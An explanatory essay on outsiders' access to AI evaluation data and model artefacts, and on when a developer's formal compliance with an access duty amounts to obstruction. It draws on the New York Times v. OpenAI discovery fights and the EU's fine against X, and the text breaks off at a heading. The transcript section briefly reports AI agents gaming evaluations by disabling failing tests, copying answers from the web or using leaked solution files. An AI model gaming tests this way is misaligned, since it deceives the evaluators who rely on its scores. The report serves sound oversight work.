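# Access to AI evaluation data and model artefacts: when formal compliance amounts to obstruction

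## What an outsider needs to check an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests an AI system using a set of tasks, a way of presenting them to the system, and a rule for scoring its responses. Companies that build large AI models usually publish evaluation results when they release one, and customers, investors and governments use those results to decide whether the model is good enough to buy or safe enough to allow. Few of these readers can check the results. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public about AI accountability, commenters named lack of access to the components of AI systems as one of the chief barriers, according to NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024).

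Some laws, court orders, contracts, licences and public pledges require developers to let other people examine their data, models or records. Such a requirement is an access duty. It works when a competent outsider can use the access to answer the question behind the duty. A developer obstructs when it satisfies the wording of the duty but arranges the access so that no outsider can answer that question. Telling working access from obstruction takes some knowledge of what checking involves.

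An outsider needs two kinds of material to check an AI evaluation. Evaluation data are the tasks, prompts, scoring code, model answers and scores that make up a test. Model artefacts are the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), dated versions, standing instructions and training data, and the documentation of all these.

### What stands behind one score

Even a plain claim such as "the model solves 60% of 500 tasks" can be hard to check. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark (a standard test) of 500 software bugs, in which the model must write a fix for each bug that passes a set of automatic tests. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two scores on this benchmark for nominally the same model, about ten points, or fifty bugs, apart. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's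 code, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still did not know which number to cite. The two teams had wrapped the model in different software, and the maintainers of the official wrapper had relabelled it in the meantime. Moghadasi and Ghaderi judged that neither team had behaved unreasonably, but that both had published too little for anyone to compare the results.

An outsider needs the tasks, the version of the benchmark and the list of tasks the tester ran. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and running a set of that size can cost thousands of dollars per model. That is a fair reason to run fewer, but 60% on the easiest 500 would show less ability than 60% on a random 500.

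An outsider also needs to see the prompts and know how the tester arrived at them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to tune prompts on one set of tasks and report results on another. The guidance counts failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes. If the tester tuned the prompts on the same 500 bugs, the 60% result is probably too high.

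A program called the scaffold, or harness, gives the model its task and tools, runs its commands and decides when to stop. Besides the scaffold's name, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for its version, the tools, the stopping rule and a fingerprint of the computing environment calculated from its contents, because whoever maintains an ordinary version label can reassign it to different contents. They examined eight papers that introduced benchmarks for AI agents (models that work through many steps with tools), and none gave such a fingerprint.

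An outsider needs the scoring code, which turns answers into passes and failures. When a program can't judge the answers, testers often have a second model grade them, and the outsider then needs the grader's version, instructions and records. The outsider also needs the rule for combining attempts, which can matter more than the grading. Under pass@k, a task counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 26% chance on every task would score about 60% with three independent attempts per task, and 26% with one.

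A transcript is a step-by-step record of what the model wrote, reasoned and did on a task, and a log is a collection of transcripts. Outsiders need them because a score of 60%, for example, doesn't show whether the model passed some tasks without doing the work. It may have found the answer online, disabled a failing test, or come across a solution file left in the test environment. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how staff built AI tools to search transcripts and used them to find and fix cases of cheating in their own evaluations.

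An outsider needs to know the exact version of the model, the provider, the date of the run, and settings such as how much reasoning the model could do and whether its safety filters were on. Companies sell access to models under short names and can switch a name to a new version without notice, so two teams that use the same name six months apart may be testing different models. A hosting company may also run a compressed copy that performs worse.

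Finally, an outsider needs to know the number of runs and the compute used. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, and some variation remains even with the randomness setting at zero. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for a score of 83% on 100 questions, which is the range to expect from other sets of similar questions. The same calculation for 300 successes in 500 gives roughly 56% to 64%. These intervals account only for chance, and a change of scaffold can move a score further. Compute matters to buyers, and to anyone estimating what an attacker on a small budget could do with a model, because one model may need a hundred times the spending of another to reach the same 60%.

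Published work often leaves these things out. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they disclosed the test's identity, the harness, the settings, the cost and the breakdown of failures. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and the four older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave any cost figure. One person did the scoring in a single pass, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, and they measure only disclosure, not whether the results are correct. Inconsistent formats also make checking harder. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of evaluation results, found 31 distinct reporting formats across 2,273 benchmarks.

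### Recomputation, reproduction and reuse

"Checking" a score can mean several different jobs, and a release that serves one may be useless for another.

Recomputation means deriving the published score again from the released records. If a developer reports that its model passed 300 of 500 tasks, the outsider runs the scoring code on the 500 recorded answers and checks whether 300 pass. This needs no access to the model. It catches arithmetic errors, faulty scoring and, if the records include transcripts, cheating by the model. It does not show whether the developer ran the test five times and released only the best run.

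Reproducing an evaluation means running the same test again on the same model and comparing the results. This requires nearly everything on the list, above all the exact version of the model, which may be held only by the developer.

Reusing a test means applying it to something else, such as a competitor's model. This does not require the original model, but documentation and legal permission become essential. Computer scientists who review research software make a similar distinction. SPLASH's *OOPSLA Artifacts* (2023), a conference's rules for such reviews, reserves the badge "Reusable" for working software that is also carefully documented and clearly organised.

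| Item | Recomputation | Reproduction | Reuse on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, with version and list | Correct answers at least | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts and scaffold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring code and rule for combining attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model answers | Yes | For comparison | No |
| Full transcripts | To find cheating | To explain differences | No |
| Exact model version and settings | No | Yes | No |
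| Number of runs | Yes | Yes | Helpful |
| Compute | No | Yes, the same limits | Enough to run the test |
| Documentation and licence to reuse | Some | Some | Yes |

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of AI coding agents, is a good example of a release that lets outsiders recompute the results. It includes the prompts, the agents' versions, a row of data for every run, and a file that matches each headline claim to the command that regenerates it. For two of the three studies, it also includes the code the agents delivered and the code that scored it. It leaves out 43 gigabytes of logs and saved computing environments, so an outsider can recheck the figures but cannot review everything the agents did to produce them.

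These terms have no settled definitions, which matters when a contract or law uses one of them. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage in other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Gundersen (2020) surveys competing definitions in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, including one in which "recomputation" means rerunning a whole experiment in a preserved copy of its original environment, which is closer to reproduction as defined above.

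On Gundersen's account, a rerun can succeed by producing the same raw outputs, by applying the same analysis to different outputs, or by reaching the same conclusion by a different route. A language model will rarely write the same 500 fixes twice, so a reproduction should aim for a score close enough to the original that chance could explain the difference. Gundersen adds that nobody can check whether a rerun produced the same outputs unless the original investigators share theirs.

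### How far into the model an outsider can see

Outsiders can have different levels of access to a model, and the usual names for these levels come from software and security testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines them for AI. With black-box access, an outsider can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each word it might have written next. White-box access gives the outsider the weights and all the internal activations (the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer), and lets them fine-tune the model (train it further). "De facto white-box" access, a term from the same paper, allows all of this except copying the weights.

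An outsider can reproduce the 60% with only black-box access to the right version of the model. Finding out whether the model could score far higher after some extra training requires deeper access. Deeper access is also riskier for the developer, because it brings the outsider closer to being able to rebuild the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit, because it yields evidence about the particular system being audited. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

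Papers define these levels of access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues allow it only at the white-box end. Charnock and colleagues' "black-box" category covers both ordinary querying and much more generous access: a version of the model without its training to refuse harmful requests, the model's raw reasoning, and safety filters that the evaluator can switch off. Two evaluators with "black-box access" may therefore have had very different chances of finding anything.

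Some questions can't be answered by examining the model, however deep the access. The best way to find out whether the 500 bugs were in the training data, for example, is to look at that data. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to data, source code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. Charnock and colleagues grade this access by how much the developer discloses. For internal results, the lowest grade is a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI, for example, once told METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. At the highest grade, the evaluator reads the full internal reports and transcripts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would add governance records and interviews with staff, who may know why a test was dropped or a threshold moved. Evaluators also need enough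 time. With only three days, even an evaluator with every kind of access will mostly run tests prepared beforehand.

### Who wants access, and what obliges a developer to give it

Developers train the models and usually hold all the material listed so far. Regulators, such as the European Union's AI Office, enforce the rules that developers must follow. Government institutes such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute run technical tests, and Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding problems before release that developers then fixed. Paid auditors are commonly hired by the company they examine, which gives them access but also a reason to stay on good terms with it. Non-profit evaluators like METR depend less on fees but still need the developer's consent to see anything private. Academics want material they can publish from, and journalists want to know whether a company's public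 claims are true. Both usually start from the product the company sells to the public. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessment of AI still relies on public information and publicly available products.

What outsiders can insist on depends on where the duty to give access comes from. A statute is the strongest source, because a regulator can demand material and fine a company that refuses. Researchers, however, can rarely invoke a statute unless it grants them a right to access. Its wording can also leave open how deep the access must go. In comments on draft EU rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, noted that the EU's AI Act refers only to access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The draft rules explicitly include model weights and hosting infrastructure.

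A court order usually arises from a lawsuit, when a judge directs one side to hand over documents or data. Judges can penalise disobedience directly with fines or rulings against the party at fault. The material generally goes to the opposing side and its experts, often on condition that they keep it confidential, so the public may learn little.

Contracts govern most deep access today, and normally only the parties can sue for breach. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers tend to negotiate each agreement separately and that the terms rarely become public. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a developer has kept to its agreement. An evaluator that sues also risks not being invited back.

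A licence gives permission on certain conditions. Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes a modified program to supply the source code too, and the copyright holder can sue those who don't. A developer that builds on software or data under such a licence must meet its conditions.

The weakest basis for access is a voluntary pledge, such as a promise to let independent experts test each new model. Critics can embarrass a company that breaks its pledge, and in some countries a consumer-protection authority can treat a false public promise as deception, but an evaluator who is refused access has no grounds to sue. Codes of practice are more binding than pledges but less binding than law. Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI, but signatories must give the AI Office up-to-date documentation of their models on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's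 *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

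## When meeting an access duty counts as obstruction

Suppose a regulator requires a developer to provide the records of a safety test. The developer keeps 500 transcripts as searchable text files, each with its score. It prints them, scans the pages, shuffles them and sends the regulator a folder of images, with the scores in a separate file that doesn't show which transcript each score belongs to. The developer has provided the records, but the regulator can't use them to check the developer's claim that the model passed 300 of the 500 tasks.

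The developer complied formally, because it did what the duty literally requires. But it did not provide effective access, because no competent outsider could use the folder to check whether the reported score is right, which is the purpose of the duty here. Formal compliance is obstruction when it is arranged in a way that prevents effective access without adequate justification, whether or not anyone can prove intent.

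A release is "arranged" only if the developer chose its form and could have chosen a better one. Whether it obstructs also depends on the purpose of the duty. A developer that releases only model answers and scoring code obstructs if the duty exists to let outsiders rerun the test, but not if it exists to let them recompute the score. A justification for restricting access is adequate if the reason given is true and no milder restriction would have addressed that reason.

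### What obstruction is not

When a developer openly refuses access, outsiders know it has broken its duty and can sue, complain to a regulator or publish the refusal. Obstruction wastes more of their time, because the developer can point to what it delivered and they have to show that it is useless. For this reason, some rules push people towards open refusal. In US lawsuits, a party that withholds material as legally privileged must say so, according to the committee notes in Justia's *Rule 34*. A developer that silently leaves out a third of the transcripts has not complied even formally, and outsiders can prove this hidden breach only by finding out that the missing files exist.

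A faulty delivery, such as corrupted files or the wrong version of a benchmark, can be an honest error or obstruction. The developer's response to a complaint is much better evidence of which it is than the delivery itself. An error becomes obstruction once the developer knows about it, could fix it and leaves it in place.

University groups and small companies often lack the staff to clean up a large archive, and a messy release may be the best they can manage. But an organisation whose own engineers search the logs every week can hardly claim that nobody can search them. A lack of staff is also hard to accept as the reason for scanning text files into images, since that takes more work than leaving the logs untidy.

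A justified restriction prevents some outsiders from answering some questions, but for a good enough reason. The most common reasons are trade secrets and user privacy. The reason has to justify the specific restriction the developer imposed. For example, privacy justifies masking people's names in a chat log, but it would not normally justify masking the name of a newspaper the chatbot quoted.

Selective publicity means publishing good results and withholding bad ones. It misleads readers, but it is not obstruction if the developer had no duty to disclose the bad results. The remedy is to create such a duty, whereas the remedy for obstruction is to enforce or reword an existing one. If the developer had promised to publish every result from a named test, omitting the bad ones would break that promise.

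### Why the wording is not enough

A developer accused of obstruction has an obvious defence: it did what the text required. The argument against that defence has three premises.

1. An access duty has a purpose beyond the handing over of material.
2. The purpose is to let outsiders check something.
3. Performance that predictably defeats the purpose of a duty does not discharge it.

A developer that hands over material in a form that predictably prevents checking still owes access if three claims hold: access duties have a purpose, that purpose is checking, and handing over material in a form that predictably defeats the purpose does not fulfil the duty. The first is hard to deny, since collecting and delivering records costs money and nobody would demand it for its own sake. The second holds for most duties to disclose evaluation data, though some access duties exist for other reasons,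 such as letting people build on a program. The argument depends most on the third. A landlord who owes a tenant a key, and hands over the key to a door he has bricked up, still owes the tenant a way in. But the comparison is limited, because a landlord and tenant agree on what keys are for, while developers and outsiders often disagree about what access is for.

#### Firms may rely on the rule as written

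Companies plan around the written rules. If a regulator can later read an unwritten demand for usability into them, a company cannot know in advance whether it has complied. This worry is serious where fines are large, and it is a direct objection to the claim that providing access that predictably fails does not meet the duty.

US courts met this problem when business records moved onto computers. During discovery, the stage before a civil trial, each side can demand relevant material from the other. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whose text appears in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 34*, a party must produce documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business, or organise and label them to match the request. If the request doesn't specify a form for electronic material, the party must produce it in the form it ordinarily uses or in a "reasonably usable" one.

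A party could still have tried to exploit the choice between the two forms by converting a searchable database into something technically readable but practically useless. In its 2006 note to the rule, the committee that drafted the electronic provisions warned parties against converting material from its ordinary form into one that is harder for the other side to use efficiently. If a party can ordinarily search the material by computer, it should not produce a version that removes or significantly degrades that ability. The developer with the scanned transcripts would breach both parts of this guidance.

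This answers much of the worry about fair warning, because a company can read the standard beforehand and apply it by looking at its own practice. The standard is also modest, since a party whose records are disorganised in ordinary use can generally hand them over as they are. Rule 34 does not settle what to do when an access duty does not mention form. A company then has a good argument against a fine for a first unusable delivery, but a much weaker one against an order to deliver again in usable form.

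Drafters sometimes choose narrow wording on purpose. A law that requires a summary of training data does not also require disclosure of the data itself just because researchers would learn more from it. A law's purpose can guide how the stated duty is performed, but it can't add a larger duty that the drafters left out.

#### People disagree about what a duty is for

Software licensing shows how to limit such disagreements and what happens when they persist. The GNU General Public License (GPL), an open-source licence published by the Free Software Foundation, requires distributors to supply the source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. Version 2 (1991) defines source code as the "preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". This bars distributors from stripping out the explanatory comments, replacing every meaningful name with random letters and handing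 over the result, even though it would still compile into a working program.

This definition depends on which version programmers, including the distributor's own, would choose to edit, so applying it does not require investigating the distributor's motives. If the distributor's staff work on a readable version but the public gets a scrambled one, the distributor has not supplied the source. The definition is harder to apply to an AI model, because a programmer can modify a model by training its weights further without seeing the data that produced them.

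TiVo's digital video recorders ran a modified version of Linux, an operating system licensed under version 2 of the GPL, and TiVo published its modified source code as the licence required. But the recorders checked for a digital signature and would not run any version that the owner had changed. The Free Software Foundation thought this defeated the purpose of the licence, which in its view was to let people control the software on their own machines. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, thought the purpose was to make companies share their improvements, and that TiVo had done so.

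Both readings were sincere and fitted the text. The Foundation responded with version 3 (2007), which requires makers of consumer products to supply the information needed to install modified software on them. Linux stayed on version 2. So the argument from purpose works only where the purpose is reasonably settled by the text or by the people who imposed the duty. Where the purpose is disputed in good faith and the wording favours the developer, outsiders do better to get the wording changed than to accuse the developer of obstruction.

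#### Usability depends on who is asking

A folder of data files is useful to a programmer but not to someone who can't program. If access must be effective for anyone who asks, every developer obstructs somebody, but if the developer decides what a competent person could manage, no developer ever obstructs. An access duty usually narrows the range of people whose abilities matter, because it exists for someone in particular: a regulator, a researcher, or an opponent's expert. It is harder to decide how much time and what tools the developer may assume that person has.

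Study 329 was a drug company's trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents. A 2001 paper reported that the drug worked and that patients tolerated it well. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., BMJ, 2015) reanalysed the trial. GlaxoSmithKline, which by then owned the drug, had already posted detailed study reports online. It also gave the reanalysts access to the case report forms, about 77,000 pages that doctors had filled in for individual patients, but only through a single remote-desktop window. Reading a third of the forms took the team about a thousand hours.

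The reanalysts still overturned the main finding. Neither paroxetine nor imipramine, the older drug in the trial, did better than placebo, and both caused more harm. The access was therefore effective for determining whether the drug worked, which the team could study largely from the reports. It was only partly effective for identifying harms that the original investigators had missed or mislabelled, and a team with less time would have learned much less. The privacy of adolescent patients is a good reason to keep such forms on a company's servers, but a weaker reason to make experienced researchers read 77,000 pages through one window.

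*State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, raised the same issue about software. Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular suspect. The defence asked for the program's source code, about 170,000 lines, so that it could test the program. Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele, offered to let the defence expert read the code on a computer under supervision and take handwritten notes, under a confidentiality agreement that set liability for a leak at $1 million. The company estimated that reading all the code at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years.

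The company offered its estimate to show that the request was impractical, but the estimate is equally good evidence that reading with a pen and notepad was not a workable way to examine this program. In 2021 an appeals court ruled that the defendant was entitled to the source code and to related records, such as bug reports and test results, under an appropriate protective order, which restricts how the parties may use confidential material. The court accepted that the company had secrets worth protecting and left the trial judge to decide on the safeguards.

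Study 329 and *Pickett* suggest a workable standard, which is whether a person with the ordinary skills for the check could do it with the ordinary tools of the trade, in a time that people in the field would think reasonable. A developer can meet this standard without catering to everyone, but not by giving a specialist access too restricted for the check.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The largest current dispute over access to an AI developer's records has produced several rulings, but no decision yet on one central accusation. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train ChatGPT's models. Other news organisations brought similar suits, and the courts combined the cases. By November 2026 the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and awaiting a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a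 full trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

The publishers needed OpenAI's training data to show which articles it had copied, and the logs of ChatGPT conversations to show whether the chatbot repeated them to users. The most detailed account of how they tried to get this evidence is their own motion of July 2026 asking the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI disputes this account, and many passages in the public version are blacked out.

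#### A locked room for the training data

In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided. The court ordered OpenAI to set it up. The News Plaintiffs said that the experts suffered nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI declined to install some of the software they had sent in advance and shut down searches that were still running.

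In November 2024 the publishers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says instead that a setup change requested by the Times wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. OpenAI says no data was lost and the Times only had to run the searches again.

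Whoever was to blame for the disruptions, a judge had approved the sandbox, and OpenAI could say that it was following an order. The publishers' stronger accusation is that OpenAI already had tools for searching its training data for their articles and had used them in an internal project called Giraffe, which studied how often the models reproduced copyrighted text. They say they learned the full extent of this only in April 2026, when an OpenAI engineer answered questions under oath for a second time. If they are right, OpenAI got approval for a cumbersome form of access by misdescribing the alternatives, which would be more serious than arranging an inspection badly.

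#### Twenty million conversations

The two sides also argued for months about how many ChatGPT conversations OpenAI should hand over. The publishers say in their motion that they first asked for a sample of 120 million, while OpenAI says the Times began by demanding 1.4 billion. OpenAI proposed 20 million, and the publishers accepted that as a first step. According to the publishers, OpenAI then refused to hand over the full sample.

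OpenAI offered to search the 20 million logs and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Whether that was enough depended on the purpose of the access, which the two sides disputed. It would have been enough if the only purpose was to find copied passages. But the publishers wanted their experts to study how ChatGPT drew on news content and how often it invented statements and attributed them to the Times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. An expert who receives only the matching conversations can't tell how common they are.

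In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing details that could identify users. OpenAI asked her to reconsider and then appealed. In a letter to the court that month, OpenAI (2025) said that removing these details from so many conversations was technically complicated, and that producing the conversations before this work was finished would greatly increase the risk to privacy. Its appeal brief of December 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) argued that the disclosure was too large to meet the requirement that discovery be proportionate, and that the judge had minimised privacy concerns she herself called sincere. The brief asked the district judge to intervene immediately. In a letter of 12 November, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "a pretext" for avoiding the production of evidence.

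District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026 and rejected the proposal to produce only matching conversations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. She had limited the request to 20 million conversations, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order already restricted what the publishers could do with the material. OpenAI says it complied, with access controls that stop the Times from copying or printing data not directly relevant to the case.

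#### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, while its appeal was pending. An AI tool had blacked out more than 19 billion items, or over a thousand per conversation by the judge's rough count. OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust". At a January hearing, according to the transcript the News Plaintiffs quote, Wang told OpenAI that it had added layers of redaction until the data was "unusable". On 22 January OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions, but the publishers say it still masked many of their own names and web addresses, which hampered their searches.

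This episode comes closest to the definition of obstruction. The order called for "de-identified" logs, and OpenAI removed identifying details, so it could claim to have met the wording, but the publishers could not use the result. Privacy justified some redaction, but it is hard to see how it justified masking the names of newspapers in a case about those newspapers. OpenAI did produce a better version within a week of the hearing, as a company correcting an honest mistake would. But that speed also shows that it could have produced a more usable version earlier, and the publishers had lost more than five weeks near the end of the period for gathering evidence.

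The term "obstruction" does not fit all of the publishers' other complaints. The motion alleges that OpenAI went on deleting conversations after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. OpenAI had objected to preservation as disproportionate and contrary to its data-retention policies, and it has said publicly that it was defending users' right to delete their own chats. If OpenAI did delete records covered by the order, it breached the order and did not comply even formally. According to the publishers, the deletions also forced OpenAI to replace more than a million conversations in the sample, and a processing error led to another 731,402 replacements. They say the sample now contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched news pages from the web while answering.

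Another dispute concerned 78 million conversations that OpenAI had stripped of identifying details for its own use by June 2023. The publishers spent months trying to get them. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from the period before it began filtering out copied text, and postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say the order covered the 78 million conversations, and that OpenAI told them in May that these had been available on the inspection machine since April 2025. They argue that OpenAI either did not know what it had put there or knew and kept quiet. Either way, having the files on the machine did the publishers little good. Rule 34 addresses this situation by requiring parties to label documents or produce them as they ordinarily keep them.

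The July motion asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to treat as established that ChatGPT substantially reproduced the publishers' work, to tell the jury so, and to award legal fees. In August OpenAI answered that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It pointed to the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on discovery. OpenAI also argued that the complaints misdescribe events and rest on practices that are routine in heavily contested cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The motion appears to have still been undecided in early November 2026.

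### Intent or effect

The publishers accuse OpenAI of acting deliberately, and OpenAI denies it. The result of a test of intent would depend on who is right about that, whereas a test of effect would depend on whether a competent outsider could use what OpenAI delivered and, if not, whether OpenAI had a good reason.

A test based on intent distinguishes people who make mistakes from people who set out to frustrate an inquiry, and the two deserve different treatment. A company that could be branded an obstructor for every clumsy delivery would also deliver as little as it could. But the evidence of intent is in the company's own emails and meetings, and legal privilege protects much of it, so the test works worst against the companies that obstruct most carefully. Large organisations may also have no single intention. A privacy team may redact heavily because it fears a leak, while the lawyers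 notice that heavy redaction suits them and don't object.

Outsiders can observe effects themselves by trying the check and recording where it fails. But under this test, a developer could be held responsible for bad luck or an outsider's incompetence, and outsiders with a grievance have a reason to exaggerate their difficulties. To guard against this, the definition of obstruction requires that the developer controlled the arrangement, that a competent person would have failed, and that no adequate justification existed.

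US discovery law uses both tests for different purposes. According to cases the News Plaintiffs cite, a court can punish a party under Rule 37 for disobeying a discovery order even without wilfulness or bad faith, though wilfulness affects how severe the penalty is. If a party loses electronic records it should have kept, and the court finds that the loss harmed the other side, it can order measures to cure the harm. It may instruct a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. Judges can infer that intent from conduct that has no other credible explanation. The News Plaintiffs also quote a 1993 committee note to Rule 37, under which parties may not read requests in a "hypertechnical" way to avoid disclosing what the requests fairly cover.

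Judge Wang's handling of OpenAI's witness shows why it is useful to start with the effect. OpenAI chose an employee, Vincent Monaco, to testify on its behalf, and his first testimony, in January 2026, was inadequate. In a passage that the motion quotes, Wang wrote that she could not tell whether the cause was too little preparation, improper preparation, a misunderstanding of the rules or some combination. She ordered him to testify again without settling the cause, because the publishers had not received the testimony they were entitled to. The second session produced the evidence on which the publishers now base their claim of intent.

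Other authorities have taken a similar approach. In 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X partly because it put obstacles in the way of researchers with a legal right to its public data. The GPL's preferred-form test also requires no finding about motive. Whether a developer has met an access duty should therefore depend on the effect of its conduct, and intent should help decide the penalty. Many AI access duties are voluntary pledges, under which nobody can order a witness back for more questions, so outsiders can show that access failed but will rarely learn why.

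## Eligibility, delay, price and terms of use

A company can run an access scheme, reply to applicants and still admit almost nobody. It decides who may apply, how long an answer takes, what access costs and what the terms of use forbid, and any of these can keep people out without an open refusal.

The best-documented example is X, formerly Twitter. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The fine included €40 million for how X treated researchers who asked for data. The researchers wanted social media posts rather than AI evaluations, but the Commission had to settle questions that come up under any access duty, such as who counts as a researcher and how long a company may take to reply.

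### Two routes to platform data

The DSA puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires them to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public security or fundamental rights.

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. The platform itself judges the applications. It must give access "without undue delay", and in real time where that is technically possible. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask for no more than their research needs.

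A right to public data is useful because a researcher studying how a false story spread may need hundreds of thousands of posts, too many to collect by scrolling. The researcher needs either the platform's API (an interface through which programs request data) or permission to scrape (collect the pages automatically).

Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act covers data that platforms do not make public, such as records of how they profile users or flag posts. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, and a national regulator vets them. The European Commission published the detailed rules in July 2025 (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025), and this access route opened that October.

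The fine concerned only Article 40(12). Marsh and Seiling (2026) write in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X confused the two provisions at several points. For example, the Commission had to explain that the requirement to belong to an institution applies only to internal data.

### How X handled applications

Article 40(12) has bound X since 28 August 2023, but for more than ten weeks X had no application procedure. Fabbri (2026) recounts in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that researchers could buy commercial access for up to $5,000 a month or write to an unpublicised email address, through which X approved nobody. X also had a free tier limited to 1,500 posts a month, a rate at which collecting a million posts would take more than 55 years.

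X introduced an application form in November 2023 but approved nobody before 26 January 2024, five months after the duty began. In May 2024 its approval rate was 4.7%, as Marsh and Seiling report. (Fabbri gives a rejection rate of 95.8%, which doesn't quite fit, but the difference is trivial.)

A low approval rate doesn't prove obstruction. Marketers and students with vague plans may have applied in large numbers, and a careful company would have turned them away. The reasons X gave for its rejections are better evidence.

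X rejected some applicants only because they worked outside the EU, although their projects concerned risks within it, and cited data protection. The Commission answered that Article 40(12) sets a geographical condition only for the research, not for the researcher. X must ensure that any transfer of data out of the EU complies with EU privacy law.

X also rejected applications because of how it read the word "solely". Researchers must use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU, and X took this to mean that the research had to be "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU. An obvious use for such a word is to stop people from getting data for research and then using it to sell advertising.

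Marsh and Seiling illustrate the effect with a researcher in the United States who studies propaganda campaigns against elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have objected that the researcher was in the wrong place, that the project would also collect posts about other countries, and that it examined how bad actors used X instead of how X worked. Yet the DSA lists harm to elections among its systemic risks. Propaganda campaigns cross borders, so few serious projects on them could meet X's condition.

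The procedure was as much of an obstacle as the criteria. X would ask an applicant for more information on one point and then reject the application on another. It gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions but often took more than a month to reply to them, and sometimes replied only after they followed up. The Commission treated a processing time of more than two months as undue delay. X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. That may explain the slowness, but a company of X's size chose that level of staffing, and a lack of staff doesn't explain why it added conditions that aren't in the law.

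*X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) describes a tracker to which researchers applying for data contribute their email exchanges with platforms. None of the tracked applicants to X received direct access, and several got stuck in long loops of what looked like pre-written questions. People with bad experiences are probably more likely to contribute, so the tracker can't give a reliable approval rate, but it is much better evidence of what the questions were like.

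The approval rate also leaves out everyone who didn't apply because they had heard about the outcomes of earlier applications. In its preliminary findings, the Commission said that X's practices had discouraged researchers. X replied that the Commission had not proved this.

#### What the successful applicants received

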